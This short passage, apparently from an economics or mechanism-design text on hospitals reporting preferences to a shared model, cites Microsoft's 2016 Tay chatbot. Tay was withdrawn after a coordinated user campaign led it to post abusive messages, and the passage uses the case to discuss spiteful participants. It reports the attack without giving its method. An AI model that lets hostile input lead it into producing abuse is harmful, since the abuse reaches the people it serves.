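People have tried to distort a shared model before. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release because it was posting abusive messages, which the company blamed on a coordinated attack by some users. Those users sent Tay messages rather than reporting preferences, so the case is little evidence of how hospitals would behave. But people who enjoy spoiling a model for others violate the assumption that each group cares only about its own valuation and charge.
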